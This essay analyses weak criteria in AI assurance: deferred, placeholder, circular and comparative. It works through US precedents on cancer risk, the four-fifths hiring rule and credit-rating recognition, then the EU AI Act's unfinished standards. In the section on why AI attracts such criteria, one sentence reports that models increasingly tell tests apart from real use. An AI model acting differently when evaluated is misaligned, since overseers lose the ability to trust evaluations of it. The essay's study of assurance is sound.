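# Circular and provisional criteria in AI assurance, and how they become requirements

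## What makes an assurance criterion circular or provisional?

AI assurance is the work of gathering and judging evidence that an AI system meets stated criteria, so that other people can rely on the result. A hospital that buys diagnostic software usually can't test it thoroughly, and neither can its patients, so an assurance provider checks it and reports the findings. The practice takes its name and much of its logic from accountancy. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) puts the British industry at more than 524 companies and about £1.01 billion of value added in 2024. The roadmap also acknowledges that technical standards for AI are still developing, which makes it unclear what criteria AI systems and their assurers should meet.

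In assurance, someone judges evidence against a criterion, which may be a published standard, a score, a threshold or an argument that a developer has to make. Many criteria in AI are provisional, meaning that their content is missing or the people who wrote them expect to replace it. Others are circular, meaning that their justification ultimately rests on the judgement they are supposed to support. An auditor can apply such criteria honestly and still produce a report from which readers learn very little.

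### The parts of an assurance judgement

Suppose a company claims that its recruitment software treats men and women alike. The evidence might be the software's ratings of several thousand past applicants, and the criterion might be that the selection rates for men and women differ by no more than a stated amount. Someone then has to judge the evidence against the criterion. Without the stated amount, nobody can tell from the ratings whether the claim holds.

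The accountants' general international standard for assurance work, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)*, sets out these relationships (Malaysian Institute of Accountants, 2022). A practitioner collects evidence and gives a conclusion meant to raise the confidence of users other than the party responsible for the subject matter. Suitable criteria must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. Criteria are reliable if different practitioners who apply them in similar circumstances would get reasonably consistent results. Vague descriptions of expectations are not suitable criteria. If the criteria are unsuitable and cannot be fixed, the practitioner must decline the job as an assurance engagement unless the law requires it, and in that case may not claim to have followed the standard. The practitioner, the responsible party and the users need not belong to three different organisations.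 ICAEW's *The five elements*, a summary by the English chartered accountants' institute, allows for a board that wants assurance about its own managers' operations.

AI assurance is seldom this strict in practice, although *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024), from the UK Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, also treats standards as essential: "without standards we have advice, not assurance".

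The terms *standard*, *evaluation* and *threshold* have different meanings in this field. A standard is an agreed way of doing something, usually reached by consensus in a standards body. Some standards only fix vocabulary or a method of measurement, so a company could follow them fully without learning how much bias is acceptable. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "evaluation" to mean any activity that measures or analyses the properties of a system or of the organisation running it. Many evaluations of AI models are benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that yield a score. A threshold is the value at which a result changes a decision. If a model scores 87% and the pass mark is 85%, the 87% is an evaluation result and the 85% is a threshold, which needs its own justification. *Reality Check* (2025) observes that benchmarks help people to set minimum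 thresholds but rarely define what counts as adequate for a given policy purpose.

An *audit* is a systematic examination by a qualified party, which checks whether an organisation's statements are accurate, whether it meets the applicable standards, or both. Auditors can check statements even where no good standard exists, for example by confirming how much computing power a company used to train a model. For checking compliance, Brundage and colleagues regard a meaningful set of safety and security standards as critical. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) uses "audit" only for checks on outcomes, mostly after deployment, and "assurance" for work that also covers the process of building the system. A *certificate* is a formal statement that something has passed. The UK government held back from certifying assurance processes partly because a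 certificate might suggest a consensus that does not exist. This concern is sound, because an audit or certificate adds formal approval without correcting a weak criterion behind it.

### Four weak forms

A **deferred criterion** refers to a standard or evaluation that no one has written yet. The EU's AI Act requires providers to mark AI-generated content by means that are "effective and robust as far as this is technically feasible", and a California law has similar wording. In June 2026, the European Commission announced a voluntary code for duties that apply from 2 August (*Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Yet *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance* (Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday, 2025) points out that neither the laws nor the code defines robustness in numbers, and that providers test with their own methods until common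 benchmarks exist.

The three researchers also ran a small trial of watermarks, hidden signals that let software recognise AI output. They made five outputs each of text, audio, images and video, then made two altered versions of each output using ordinary changes such as paraphrase, compression or added noise. The detectors recognised 9 of 10 text and audio originals but only 1 of 20 altered versions. They recognised all 10 image and video originals and 19 of 20 altered versions. Five outputs per medium are far too few to set a threshold, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that a numerical test would separate strong schemes from weak ones.

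Legislatures commonly defer criteria to later rules, and this can work well. The US Clean Air Act directs the Environmental Protection Agency to set pollutant levels. Rules implementing the Americans with Disabilities Act require conformance to the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines, though the Act itself names no web standard. Current AI cases include the unfinished European standards for high-risk systems and the safety levels that Anthropic named in its first safety policy before defining them.

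A **placeholder** is a criterion with content that people can apply today, used until a better-founded one is ready. *VERA-MH* (2026) describes a benchmark for AI in mental health, in which simulated personas talk with a chatbot and a rubric determines the scores. The rubric reflects current understanding of best practice, and its designers expect that it might change with new evidence, consensus, model capabilities or regulation. The rubric is not circular as long as that understanding comes from somewhere other than the chatbots under test.

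A **circular criterion** may look finished, which makes it harder to spot. *Deprecating Benchmarks* (2025) reports that some flawed benchmarks survive as de facto standards simply because of their historical ties to influential models. If laboratories report a score because customers expect it, and customers expect it because laboratories report it, the benchmark's authority comes from its own use.

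A **comparative criterion** accepts a system because it is no worse than some other system. Many AI developers reason this way about *marginal risk*, the difference in risk between a new model and a chosen baseline, which may be a competitor's model or the company's own previous one. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) notes a precedent in European transport regulation, under which a new system may introduce no more risk than the existing state of the art. The comparison is informative if someone has independently established that the baseline is acceptable. If the baseline was itself accepted by comparison with an earlier system, the criterion starts to become circular.

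| Form | Can anyone apply it today? | What would mend it |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred | No, or only by guesswork | An author, a deadline and a published test |
| Placeholder | Yes | Better evidence, and someone with the power to replace it |
| Circular | Yes, often easily | A fact or a decision from outside the loop |
| Comparative | Yes, once someone picks a baseline | An absolute limit, or separate grounds for accepting the baseline |

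One form can also turn into another. A company facing a deferred criterion may adopt its own placeholder. If competitors copy the placeholder and a regulator then points to what companies do, the criterion becomes circular without anyone intending it.

### A loop, worked through

Take an invented country that regulates chatbots offering health advice.

1. The law requires providers to carry out "appropriate" testing for dangerous answers.
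2. The regulator's guidance equates appropriate testing with best practice.
3. An industry handbook equates best practice with what the leading firms do. At present each of them puts 500 health questions to its chatbot and releases the product if no answer is dangerous.
4. When a customer asks why they settled on 500, the leading firms reply that this number satisfies the law.

All of these statements are true, and an auditor could confirm that a given firm asked its 500 questions. But if all the leading firms ask *x* questions, then best practice is *x*, the law requires at least *x*, and the firms comply, whether *x* is 50 or 5,000. The flaw is that the rule gives no reason to prefer one number over the other. It does constrain newcomers, who are in breach if they ask fewer questions than the established firms, but it requires the leading firms, as a group, to do only what they already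 do.

Now suppose the health ministry studies injuries from bad advice and decides to tolerate at most one dangerous answer in 1,000. Assume that the test questions are a random sample of what patients ask and that graders recognise dangerous answers. If the true rate of dangerous answers is *p*, the chance that *n* questions produce none is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. For a 95% chance of catching at least one failure at a rate of 1 in 1,000, a firm needs 0.999<sup>*n*</sup> to be 0.05 or less, which takes about 3,000 questions. If a firm asks only 500 questions and finds no dangerous answers, it still cannot rule out a rate of nearly 6 in 1,000 at the same confidence. The industry's practice is therefore too weak, even though the firms agree on it.

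The ministry's limit is partly a value judgement, which people may dispute, but it breaks the loop because it is not based on the firms' conduct. The guidance could also have been based on injury records, or the handbook on a study of how many dangerous products a 500-question test lets through. One such link to an outside fact is enough to break the loop, provided somebody would change the number if the fact changed.

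Article 55 of the AI Act comes close to being circular. It requires providers of the largest general-purpose models to evaluate them "in accordance with standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) notes that the Act does not prescribe what is sufficient, so providers have to define it while evaluation methods are still in dispute. The requirement is not fully circular, because independent researchers also help to establish the state of the art.

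Something similar is true of the assurance method that Kim and colleagues propose, which grades systems against a table of best practices. They tried it on a document-tagging tool in a private firm and a housing-allocation tool in a public agency, and interviewed six experts. The results were encouraging, but they did not try to show that better process causes better outcomes. Doing so would supply the outside fact, but they say it would take long studies across many fields.

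### Why AI attracts such criteria

Rule-makers often have to write for systems that do not exist yet. Ziosi and colleagues find that the main AI risk-management standards address narrow systems and largely predate general-purpose AI. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that major legislation takes years, while the best systems improve markedly from month to month. Their example is legal thresholds based on the computing power used in training. Developers have since learned to improve a model's performance by using more computation when it answers, which those thresholds do not count.

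The measurement of AI risk also lags. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that prevents continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Frontier AI developers more often rely on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards. These thresholds are proxies for risk that don't specify how likely or severe the harm would be. Developers use them partly because nobody can yet give robust, quantified assurance that a general-purpose system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Bengio and colleagues add that many benchmarks don't measure the ability they are named for, and that models have become more likely to distinguish a test from real use. A regulator who wanted a limit like the invented ministry's might therefore have no reliable way to check whether a system met it.

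That leaves policymakers with what the same report calls an "evidence dilemma": acting early can entrench measures that do not work, and waiting can leave society exposed. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* interprets the vagueness of the EU rules as deliberate restraint, since detailed prescriptions would be fragile and soon obsolete. That is a good reason to defer the details if a capable body is responsible for supplying them, but a much weaker one if no one is.

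### Hardening, refinement and abandonment

*Hardening* is the process by which a criterion adopted as temporary or voluntary becomes binding or difficult to change. It has four observable signs.

A criterion most plainly becomes a requirement when it has legal effect. This matters even to auditors, because under the Malaysian Institute of Accountants' text of ISAE 3000, practitioners presume that criteria set by law are suitable unless something indicates otherwise.

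Another sign is that people repeat a figure but no longer mention why it was chosen or what warnings came with it. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes how developers and others use benchmarks to sort "safe" models from "unsafe" ones until the benchmarks become de facto standards, and how their flaws then carry over into public and commercial ideas of what AI is.

Firms that have paid to comply with a criterion have something to lose if it changes. Certifying a cybersecurity product under the Common Criteria, an international scheme, took six months to a year on average, according to a 2021 survey that the UK government cites, and many firms stayed out because of the cost.

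The last sign is that nobody is responsible for revising the criterion. *Deprecating Benchmarks* notes that AI laboratories have little incentive to retire a benchmark that makes their own models look superior.

No single sign shows whether a criterion is provisional. A legal limit with a working review procedure is binding but still open to correction, while a voluntary benchmark can be impossible to change. Making a provisional criterion permanent isn't always a mistake, since good evidence may have come to support it by then.

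Two other outcomes are possible. *Refinement* means revising the criterion in light of evidence or experience. The European Commission has assigned its AI Office to review the code on AI-generated content at least every two years, which creates an opportunity for refinement but doesn't guarantee it. *Abandonment* means that people stop using the criterion or a government withdraws it, for reasons that may have little to do with its quality. US Executive Order 14110 of 2023 called for state-of-the-art tools to trace the origin of content, and the next administration rescinded the order in 2025. Nemecek and colleagues argue that such reversals make companies reluctant to invest in watermarking at all.

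## How did stopgap criteria become fixed in other fields?

Most criteria in AI assurance are too new for anyone to know whether they will become fixed, improve or disappear, but some criteria in older fields have been around long enough to tell. In the United States, the regulators of food, hiring and securities each had to set a criterion before there was agreement on what it should be. Food regulators chose a one-in-a-million risk of cancer, and hiring regulators chose a ratio of four-fifths between the hiring rates of different groups. Both numbers began as placeholders. Securities regulators relied on "nationally recognized" credit rating agencies without defining the phrase, and the recognition of agencies became circular.

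### One in a million

Shortly before Thanksgiving in 1959, traces of a cancer-causing weedkiller turned up in American cranberries, and the health secretary advised people not to buy them. The scare nearly ruined the industry. *The Myth of 10-6 as a Definition of Acceptable Risk* (Kelly, 1991) recounts that the secretary then asked the National Cancer Institute to help establish which carcinogens were safe, and at what levels. The institute's director gave part of the problem to Nathan Mantel, a biostatistician, asking him how many laboratory animals it takes to establish that a substance is safe.

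Mantel and Bryan argued in *"Safety" Testing of Carcinogenic Agents* (1961) that no number of animals can establish absolute safety. As with the chatbots that passed 500 health questions, a clean result only sets an upper limit on the risk. If none of 100 dosed mice develops a tumour, the true risk could still be as high as 4.5%, at 99% confidence. A thousand tumour-free mice lower that limit only to 0.46%. Showing directly that a risk is below 1 in 100 million would take some 460 million mice, all tumour-free. Mantel and Bryan therefore proposed that regulators pick a tiny risk, call it "virtual safety", and estimate the matching dose by extrapolation.

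They assumed that risk follows a bell curve as the dose falls, and they chose a deliberately gentle slope, on which each tenfold cut in dose lowers the risk by one standard deviation. In the example of 100 healthy mice, a risk of 4.5% lies 1.695 standard deviations below the middle of the curve, and a risk of 1 in 100 million lies 5.612 below it. The gap is 3.917, so the dose has to fall by a factor of 10<sup>3.917</sup>, or about 8,300. With 1,000 healthy mice, the factor is only about 1,000. Companies therefore had a reason to test thoroughly, because testing more animals could get them a higher permitted dose.

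Mantel and Bryan called their risk level of 1 in 100 million arbitrary and wrote that other definitions could replace it "as conditions require". When Kelly's team asked Mantel about it three decades later, he replied, "We just pulled it out of a hat." Another scientist took up the idea in *Proposal for Toxicity-Testing of Drugs* but disliked having any fixed level. In that scientist's view, a cancer drug might count as virtually safe at a risk of 1 in 100 or even higher, while a decorative cosmetic might need a limit stricter than 1 in 100 million.

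The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a number for a narrower purpose, regulating drug residues in meat. Farmers were giving cattle diethylstilbestrol (DES), a growth promoter that causes cancer, and the law allowed this as long as no residue was found in the meat. As chemists' instruments improved, they could detect residues that earlier methods had missed, so "no residue" came to depend on the sensitivity of the test. Joseph Rodricks, then an FDA scientist, recalls in his memoir *When Risk Assessment Came to Washington* (2019) that the lawyer Peter Hutt proposed defining "safe doses" for carcinogens instead. In 1973 the agency proposed using Mantel and Bryan's figure of 1 in 100 million, but the 1977 rule used 1 in 1 million.

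The tolerated risk rose a hundredfold, to one in a million, but the permitted dose rose only about sevenfold on Mantel and Bryan's slope, because one in a million lies 4.753 standard deviations below the middle of the curve. The FDA's commissioner had asked the public to comment on the threshold, and according to Kelly the agency received two comments. Kelly treats the matter as settled in 1977, but according to a later FDA notice, the final rule that entered the federal code dates from December 1987.

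Under the rule, the FDA treats a residue as nonexistent if its risk is below 1 in 1 million. The agency explained in 2002 that a residue can legally count as "no residue" even when the approved method detects it. Kelly stresses that its regulators meant the figure as a level below which they would not investigate, and expressly declined to call it an acceptable risk. Other agencies came to treat it as a maximum. Kelly compares this to a rule that counts a car moving at less than one mile an hour as standing still, which someone then misreads as the speed limit for a motorway.

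One in a million went from a floor for drug residues to a ceiling for polluted land partly because agencies needed a threshold. The FDA and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) both took up systematic cancer risk assessment in the mid-1970s. *If Cumulative Risk Assessment Is the Answer, What Is the Question?* recounts that the Supreme Court struck down a workplace limit on benzene in 1980 because the regulator had not first found a significant risk. Agencies then had a strong reason to quantify risk, and they needed something to compare their estimates with. One in a million was already in print, and a former FDA lawyer told Kelly that people had repeated it until it seemed to be firm policy.

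Kelly's team rang the White House, the EPA, the FDA, Greenpeace and many others, and nobody could document the figure's origin. One official thought it was the chance of being struck by lightning. Another said that it had seemed "doable". Of all these histories, this is the clearest case of people repeating a figure after losing the reason for it. Kelly was a toxicology consultant writing about the cost of cleaning up waste sites, and argues against the figure with corresponding force. Kelly's account of its origin is still convincing, because Mantel and Bryan's own text supports it. The claim that society has wasted billions has less support, since Kelly doesn't estimate how many cancers the clean-ups prevented.

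The figure of 1 in 1 million became less fixed than the word "myth" suggests. In 1986 EPA guidance for Superfund, the federal programme for cleaning up hazardous waste, gave a range from 1 in 10 million to 1 in 10,000. The binding plan of 1990 narrowed this to between 1 in 1 million and 1 in 10,000, made 1 in 1 million a "point of departure", and let officials choose a level to suit the site. This refinement restored something close to the figure's original meaning. Elsewhere, officials quoted 1 in 1 million but applied many different levels. Kelly cites a comparison in which the target risks in different EPA rules on arsenic differed a millionfold, and a review of 132 federal decisions that put the level regulators tolerated in practice at about 1 in 10,000.

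Federal regulations for animal drugs still tie "no significant increase" in cancer risk to 1 in 1 million, according to the eCFR, the government's online edition of those regulations. A drug's maker may propose an alternate procedure for the calculation.

Mantel and Bryan made a good argument for the limit of 1 in 1 million before it was adopted. A regulator who insists on zero risk will in practice accept a trial in which no animal falls ill, but that result in 100 animals is compatible with a risk of 4.5%. Although the limit of 1 in 1 million is arbitrary, it protects people far better, when properly applied, than a requirement of zero risk that nobody can verify.

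### Four-fifths

In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the US Supreme Court considered an employer that required a high-school diploma and a general intelligence test. Both requirements excluded Black candidates disproportionately, and neither bore much relation to doing the job well. The Court held that such a requirement can violate Title VII of the Civil Rights Act, the main federal law against workplace discrimination, even if the employer meant no harm. Lawyers call this *disparate impact*. The Court did not say how large a disparity had to be to matter, and almost any test produces some disparity.

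Thomas (2009), in *Shortcomings of the 80% Rule*, traces the 80% figure to a panel of 32 professionals that California's Fair Employment Practice Commission assembled in 1971. The commission published the figure in guidelines the following year. It became a national standard in 1978, when four federal bodies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and the Department of Justice, jointly adopted the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures.

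The four-fifths rule compares selection rates, the share of applicants an employer selects from each group. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, federal enforcement agencies will "generally" regard a rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. Under the same paragraph, a smaller difference may still count if it is both statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if the numbers are small. In questions and answers published in 1979, the agencies called four-fifths a rule of thumb, not a legal definition. They wanted a practical way to keep their attention on serious discrepancies.

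Suppose an employer hires 40% of the men who apply and 30% of the women. The ratio is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75, which is below 0.8. How much this gap means depends on how many people applied. The last column below shows how often luck would produce a gap at least this wide, in either direction, if men and women both had a 35% chance of being hired.

| Applicants in each group | Men and women hired | Ratio | Chance of such a gap by luck |
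|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 8 and 6 | 0.75 | About 62% |
| 200 | 80 and 60 | 0.75 | About 4% |
| 2,000 | 800 and 600 | 0.75 | Less than one in a billion |

In the smallest firm, hiring one more woman would raise the ratio to 0.875, well above the 0.8 threshold. With 20 applicants in each group, an unbiased procedure produces a ratio below 0.8 for one sex or the other about 59% of the time. Large employers have the opposite problem. If a company receives 10,000 applications from each group and hires 40% of the men and 38% of the women, the ratio is 0.95, well above the threshold, yet chance alone would produce a gap that wide only about 0.4% of the time. The guidelines also mention practical significance, because a gap of two percentage points may be too small to matter even when chance is unlikely to explain it.

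The ratio also doesn't show how high the underlying rates are. In a Saylor Academy textbook exercise, 52 of 62 men and 36 of 58 women pass a test, a ratio of 0.74. That is almost the same as in the table, but the gap is 22 percentage points instead of 10, so 120 people are enough to make luck an unlikely explanation. A gap at least this large would arise by luck about 1% of the time. The disparity would look far worse if the employer counted failures instead of passes, because 16% of the men failed, compared with 38% of the women.

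Even a reliable ratio settles only part of a legal claim. The claimant must also show that a particular practice caused the disparity. The employer can then show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. If the employer succeeds, the claimant can still win by showing that the employer refused to adopt an equally effective alternative. A test can therefore be lawful with a ratio of 0.6 or unlawful with a ratio of 0.85.

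Writers soon dropped the qualifications. In 1979 an article in the journal *Management Science*, *An Analysis of the EEOCC "Four-Fifths" Rule*, summarised the guidelines as meaning that below four-fifths, disproportionate impact "will be concluded". Raghavan and Kim, writing in the *Georgetown Law Technology Review*, find that many efforts to make hiring algorithms fair treat the four-fifths rule as a measure of compliance with discrimination law. Watkins and Chen (2024) found the ratio in the toolkits that programmers use to check algorithms for bias, where it is often called "disparate impact", the name of a legal claim with several stages. The testing company ASC goes further and tells employers that they are "legally required" to follow the guideline, for AI tools as for any other selection procedure.

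The four-fifths ratio appealed to programmers because it takes only two rates and one division, and can be checked in a nightly test. Its simplicity had also appealed to the agencies, which had to deal with employers that had no statistician. *The Four-Fifths Rule for Assessing Adverse Impact (2004)* describes the rule as intuitively appealing and simple to calculate, but finds many ambiguities in its definition and use. Before 1978, employers had no common federal figure to check against, so even a crude one was an improvement.

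New York City uses the ratio differently. Its Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, covers automated tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion in hiring and promotion. An employer may not use such a tool unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice before using the tool.

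If the tool selects people, the city's rules require the auditor to calculate the selection rate for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two, then divide each rate by that of the most selected group. If the tool gives scores, the auditor instead uses the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample. The auditor may leave out a group that makes up less than 2% of the data.

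In the terms of the previous section, Local Law 144 requires evidence but sets no criterion for passing. The employer in the example could publish its ratio of 0.75, notify its candidates and keep using the tool without violating this law, though it might still be violating other discrimination laws. A reader who wants to know whether 0.75 is acceptable has to find a threshold elsewhere, and four-fifths is the obvious choice. The city avoided turning a rule of thumb into a legal limit, but as a result the audit doesn't establish whether a tool is acceptable.

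Meanwhile, the federal source of the figure is disappearing. In June 2026 the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issued an opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, which concludes that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional. Its central argument is that employers who fear liability for unequal results will start making decisions by race. It cites the fire department of New Haven, Connecticut, which discarded the results of a promotion exam after white firefighters outperformed the others. Former agency leaders replied, in a response summarised by the law firm Husch Blackwell, that decades of Supreme Court decisions had found no such conflict with the Constitution, and that the opinion relies on a concurrence that only one justice signed.

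The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed the guidelines from its own hiring rules. The EEOC planned to rescind its version in November 2026, effective January 2027, according to the National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026), and Law360 reported that the agency had sent the rescission to the White House for review. These changes don't depend on whether four-fifths is a good threshold, since the constitutional objection would apply equally to seven-tenths or nine-tenths. The statistical weaknesses that researchers had pointed out since the 1970s played little part in them.

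Disparate impact remains in the statute, and private claimants and state agencies can still enforce it. National Law Review points out that employers would still face liability but would lose the accepted method for proving that a test is related to the job, along with the protection it gave them. Courts and the software toolkits may go on using the guidelines' principles anyway, and the toolkits don't need the EEOC's approval to do so.

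### Nationally recognized

The credit rating case concerns a rule that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rewrote in 1975. The rule sets how much capital stockbrokers must hold, so that a broker in trouble can still pay its customers. When a broker counts its bonds towards that capital, it must deduct a percentage of their value in case the price falls. The SEC wanted a smaller deduction for safer bonds, so someone had to say which bonds were safe.

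The SEC used ratings that investors already relied on, rather than assessing thousands of bonds itself or trusting brokers to assess their own. A bond qualified for the smaller deduction if at least two "nationally recognized statistical rating organizations" had placed it in one of their top four categories. The words "nationally recognized" were meant to stop brokers from finding a firm that would rate anything highly. But the SEC did not define the phrase, and neither the rule nor any statute set out a procedure for obtaining the designation.

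SEC staff decided by letter which rating agencies counted as recognised. They treated Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch as recognised from the start, and other firms could write in to ask for the same treatment. The staff came to give most weight to whether the country's main users of ratings accepted a firm's ratings as credible and reliable. This criterion described the three established agencies reasonably well, but a newcomer would struggle to win that acceptance without already being recognised.

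To obtain the designation, a new agency with excellent analysts still needed large investors to use its ratings. Many of those investors needed ratings that satisfied their regulators, and only designated agencies could supply them. The new agency's ratings might be more accurate, but they could not reduce a broker's deduction, so a broker who bought them would still have to consult a designated agency. The investors' reluctance then counted as evidence that the market did not recognise the new agency. This loop did not depend on how often an agency's ratings turned out to be right. US regulators clear many medical devices for resembling a device already on the market, but a new manufacturer can at least point to the device that its own resembles.

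The circularity grew stronger as other rules adopted the term, including those that determined which debt a money-market fund could buy. Congress also used it in a 1984 law on mortgage securities. Each new use made the designation more valuable. The SEC admitted four more agencies in the 1980s and early 1990s, but mergers among them and with the established firms had brought the number back to three by the end of 2000. In 1997 the SEC proposed a formal definition but never adopted it. Egan-Jones, a small agency that charged investors rather than the companies it rated, first sought the designation in 1998 and waited nine years for it.

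All three established agencies rated the energy company Enron as a sound investment until four days before it filed for bankruptcy in December 2001. Congress eventually responded with the Credit Rating Agency Reform Act of 2006, which replaced staff letters with registration. To register, an agency generally needed three years in business and statements from at least ten large institutional investors that had used its ratings. The SEC had 90 days to grant the application or begin proceedings to refuse it.

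The statute still relied on the opinion of users, but it now required ten willing clients, which a good small firm could find, instead of national acceptance, which only an established firm could achieve. Egan-Jones registered in December 2007. The Act also barred the SEC from regulating the substance of ratings or the methods behind them, so a registered agency had satisfied the government about its customers, procedures and disclosures, but not about its accuracy.

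By then the agencies had given their highest ratings to large quantities of securities built from American home loans, many of which collapsed in 2007 and 2008. The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 went further, removing references to ratings from several statutes and requiring every federal agency to replace those in its own rules with another standard of creditworthiness. In December 2013 the SEC removed them from the brokers' capital rule, where the phrase had first appeared. A broker may now decide for itself that a bond carries only a minimal amount of credit risk, provided that it follows written policies for doing so.

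The SEC seems to have chosen ratings in 1975 because they were an outside opinion, were available for most bonds, and gave two brokers holding the same bond the same answer. Under the rule that replaced them, the two brokers may reach different answers, and each has money at stake. The registration system remains, with about ten agencies, and the three that the SEC began with still issue the great majority of ratings.

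### Arbitrary numbers and missing owners

The most arbitrary of the three criteria has arguably done the least damage, which suggests that arbitrary origins are not the whole problem. Mantel chose a number arbitrarily and said so openly. Because it was a number, Kelly could compare it with 132 other decisions, and the 1990 Superfund plan could set a range around it. Critics of the four-fifths rule could likewise calculate how often it would flag an employer that had not discriminated. Nobody could make such calculations about "nationally recognized", and it was removed only after two financial scandals.

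These criteria all caused trouble when people used them for a purpose they weren't designed for. A screening level for meat became a target for contaminated soil. A rule of thumb for deciding which employers deserved a closer look became something for engineers to optimise. A shortcut in a rule about brokers' capital came to determine what money-market funds could buy. In each case the borrowers seem to have assumed from the earlier use that someone had already justified the criterion. Political scientists and economists use theories of path dependence to explain why such choices persist, but at this stage people copied existing criteria simply because it was much easier than devising new ones.

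Each of these criteria was open to revision. Mantel and Bryan invited other figures, the employment agencies said theirs was not a legal definition, and the SEC was free to amend its own rule. The cases differed in whether any one body could change the criterion everywhere it was used. The FDA controlled its rule for animal drugs but had no say over waste sites. The SEC could define its own term, but by the 2000s statutes and other regulators' rules depended on it, so removing it completely required Congress. The Uniform Guidelines belonged to several agencies, and the EEOC's notice of its planned rescission acknowledges that the others may go on interpreting and applying them as before.

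The outcomes also differ, which matters to anyone who plans to withdraw a weak criterion. The Superfund plan kept the one-in-a-million figure but changed its role. The SEC's 2013 amendment replaced a shared judgement with each broker's own. Rescinding the hiring guidelines would put nothing in their place, and employers would again face the question that *Griggs* left open in 1971, of how large a disparity must be before it counts.

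## How can EU law require AI to meet standards that are not finished?

The EU's AI Act classes hiring software as *high-risk*, along with AI used in education, credit, policing and several other fields. Most of the duties fall on the *provider*, normally the company that developed the system. Article 9 requires the provider to reduce risks until the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable". Article 10 requires training and test data to be "sufficiently representative", and Article 15 requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy. The Act sets no numerical threshold for any of these requirements, and Article 9 does not specify who decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

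Legislators expected technical standards to specify the details of the AI Act's requirements. The standards were unfinished when the Act became law in 2024, and by October 2026 only one of them had legal effect. In July 2026, days before the duties for hiring software were due to begin, the EU postponed those duties by 16 months.

### From a broad duty to a presumption

*The European approach to regulating AI through technical standards* explains that the EU modelled this arrangement on its product safety rules, not on its earlier laws about data and online platforms. The law states what a product must achieve, and standards bodies work out how. For high-risk AI, the process has five steps.

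1. The Act sets the duties. Articles 9 to 15 concern the system itself. Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system, which means documented procedures for designing, testing and monitoring its products.
2. The Commission requests standards. In May 2023 it sent a request to CEN and CENELEC, two private European organisations whose members are the national standards bodies. The request covers ten areas, including risk management, data quality, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity.
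3. A joint committee of the two organisations, JTC 21, writes the drafts by consensus. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Standard Setting*, the national bodies then gather comments, and consultants check each draft against the request.
4. The Commission reviews the finished standard. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the Official Journal, the EU's gazette.
5. A provider that follows the cited standard gains a *presumption of conformity* with the legal requirements that the standard covers.

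The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the presumption moves the burden of proof to the public authorities, who must show that the system does not conform. A provider can ignore the standard and still comply with the Act, but it must then prove compliance itself. The presumption covers only the requirements that the standard covers. Each cited standard has an annex that matches its clauses to the articles of the Act. A provider that follows a standard on logging, for example, gains no presumption under the article on accuracy.

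Article 41 lets the Commission write *common specifications* if the standards bodies refuse its request, miss the deadline or deliver something inadequate, and if it doesn't expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. Common specifications give the same presumption of conformity as harmonised standards, but they are harder to depart from, because a provider that does so must show that its own solution is at least equivalent. Once the Commission cites a standard on the same subject, it must repeal the overlapping specification. The law therefore provides for the end of this placeholder, which was not the case for the four-fifths rule or the one-in-a-million figure.

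The Commission seems to have had grounds to use this power since 2025, when the standards bodies missed their deadlines. But in July 2026 the EU's legislators still listed common specifications among the aids that were not yet available.

### Where the standards stand

The Commission first asked for the standards by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025, according to the European Parliament's research briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated in October 2026.

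The first standard to complete the process was EN 18286, on quality management. Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026) dates its adoption to 12 July 2026 and its citation to 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) declares that it "changes everything". The standard sets out how providers in any sector can set up and maintain a quality management system, which is one of the ten areas in the Commission's request.

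The other standards were at various stages in July, when Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) listed the status of each. The European Parliament briefing describes them as still under development in October.

| Subject | Number | Stage in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | Public consultation until 30 July |
| Cybersecurity | prEN 18282 | Public consultation until 30 July |
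| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | Public consultation until 20 August |
| Computer vision | prEN 18281 | Consultation over, new vote to come |
| Bias | prEN 18283 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |
| Data quality and governance | prEN 18284 | With the Commission, consultation expected in September |

Part of the delay was predictable. The Commission's Joint Research Centre noted in 2024 that a standard written from scratch takes a long time because so many parties have to agree on it. European bodies normally save time by adopting an international standard, but the international standards for AI did not always fit. The Commission concluded that the existing one on AI management had different goals and definitions from the Act, so it asked for a new one. The drafters also started from a request that predated the final text of the Act, and the Commission had to revise that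 request in June 2025.

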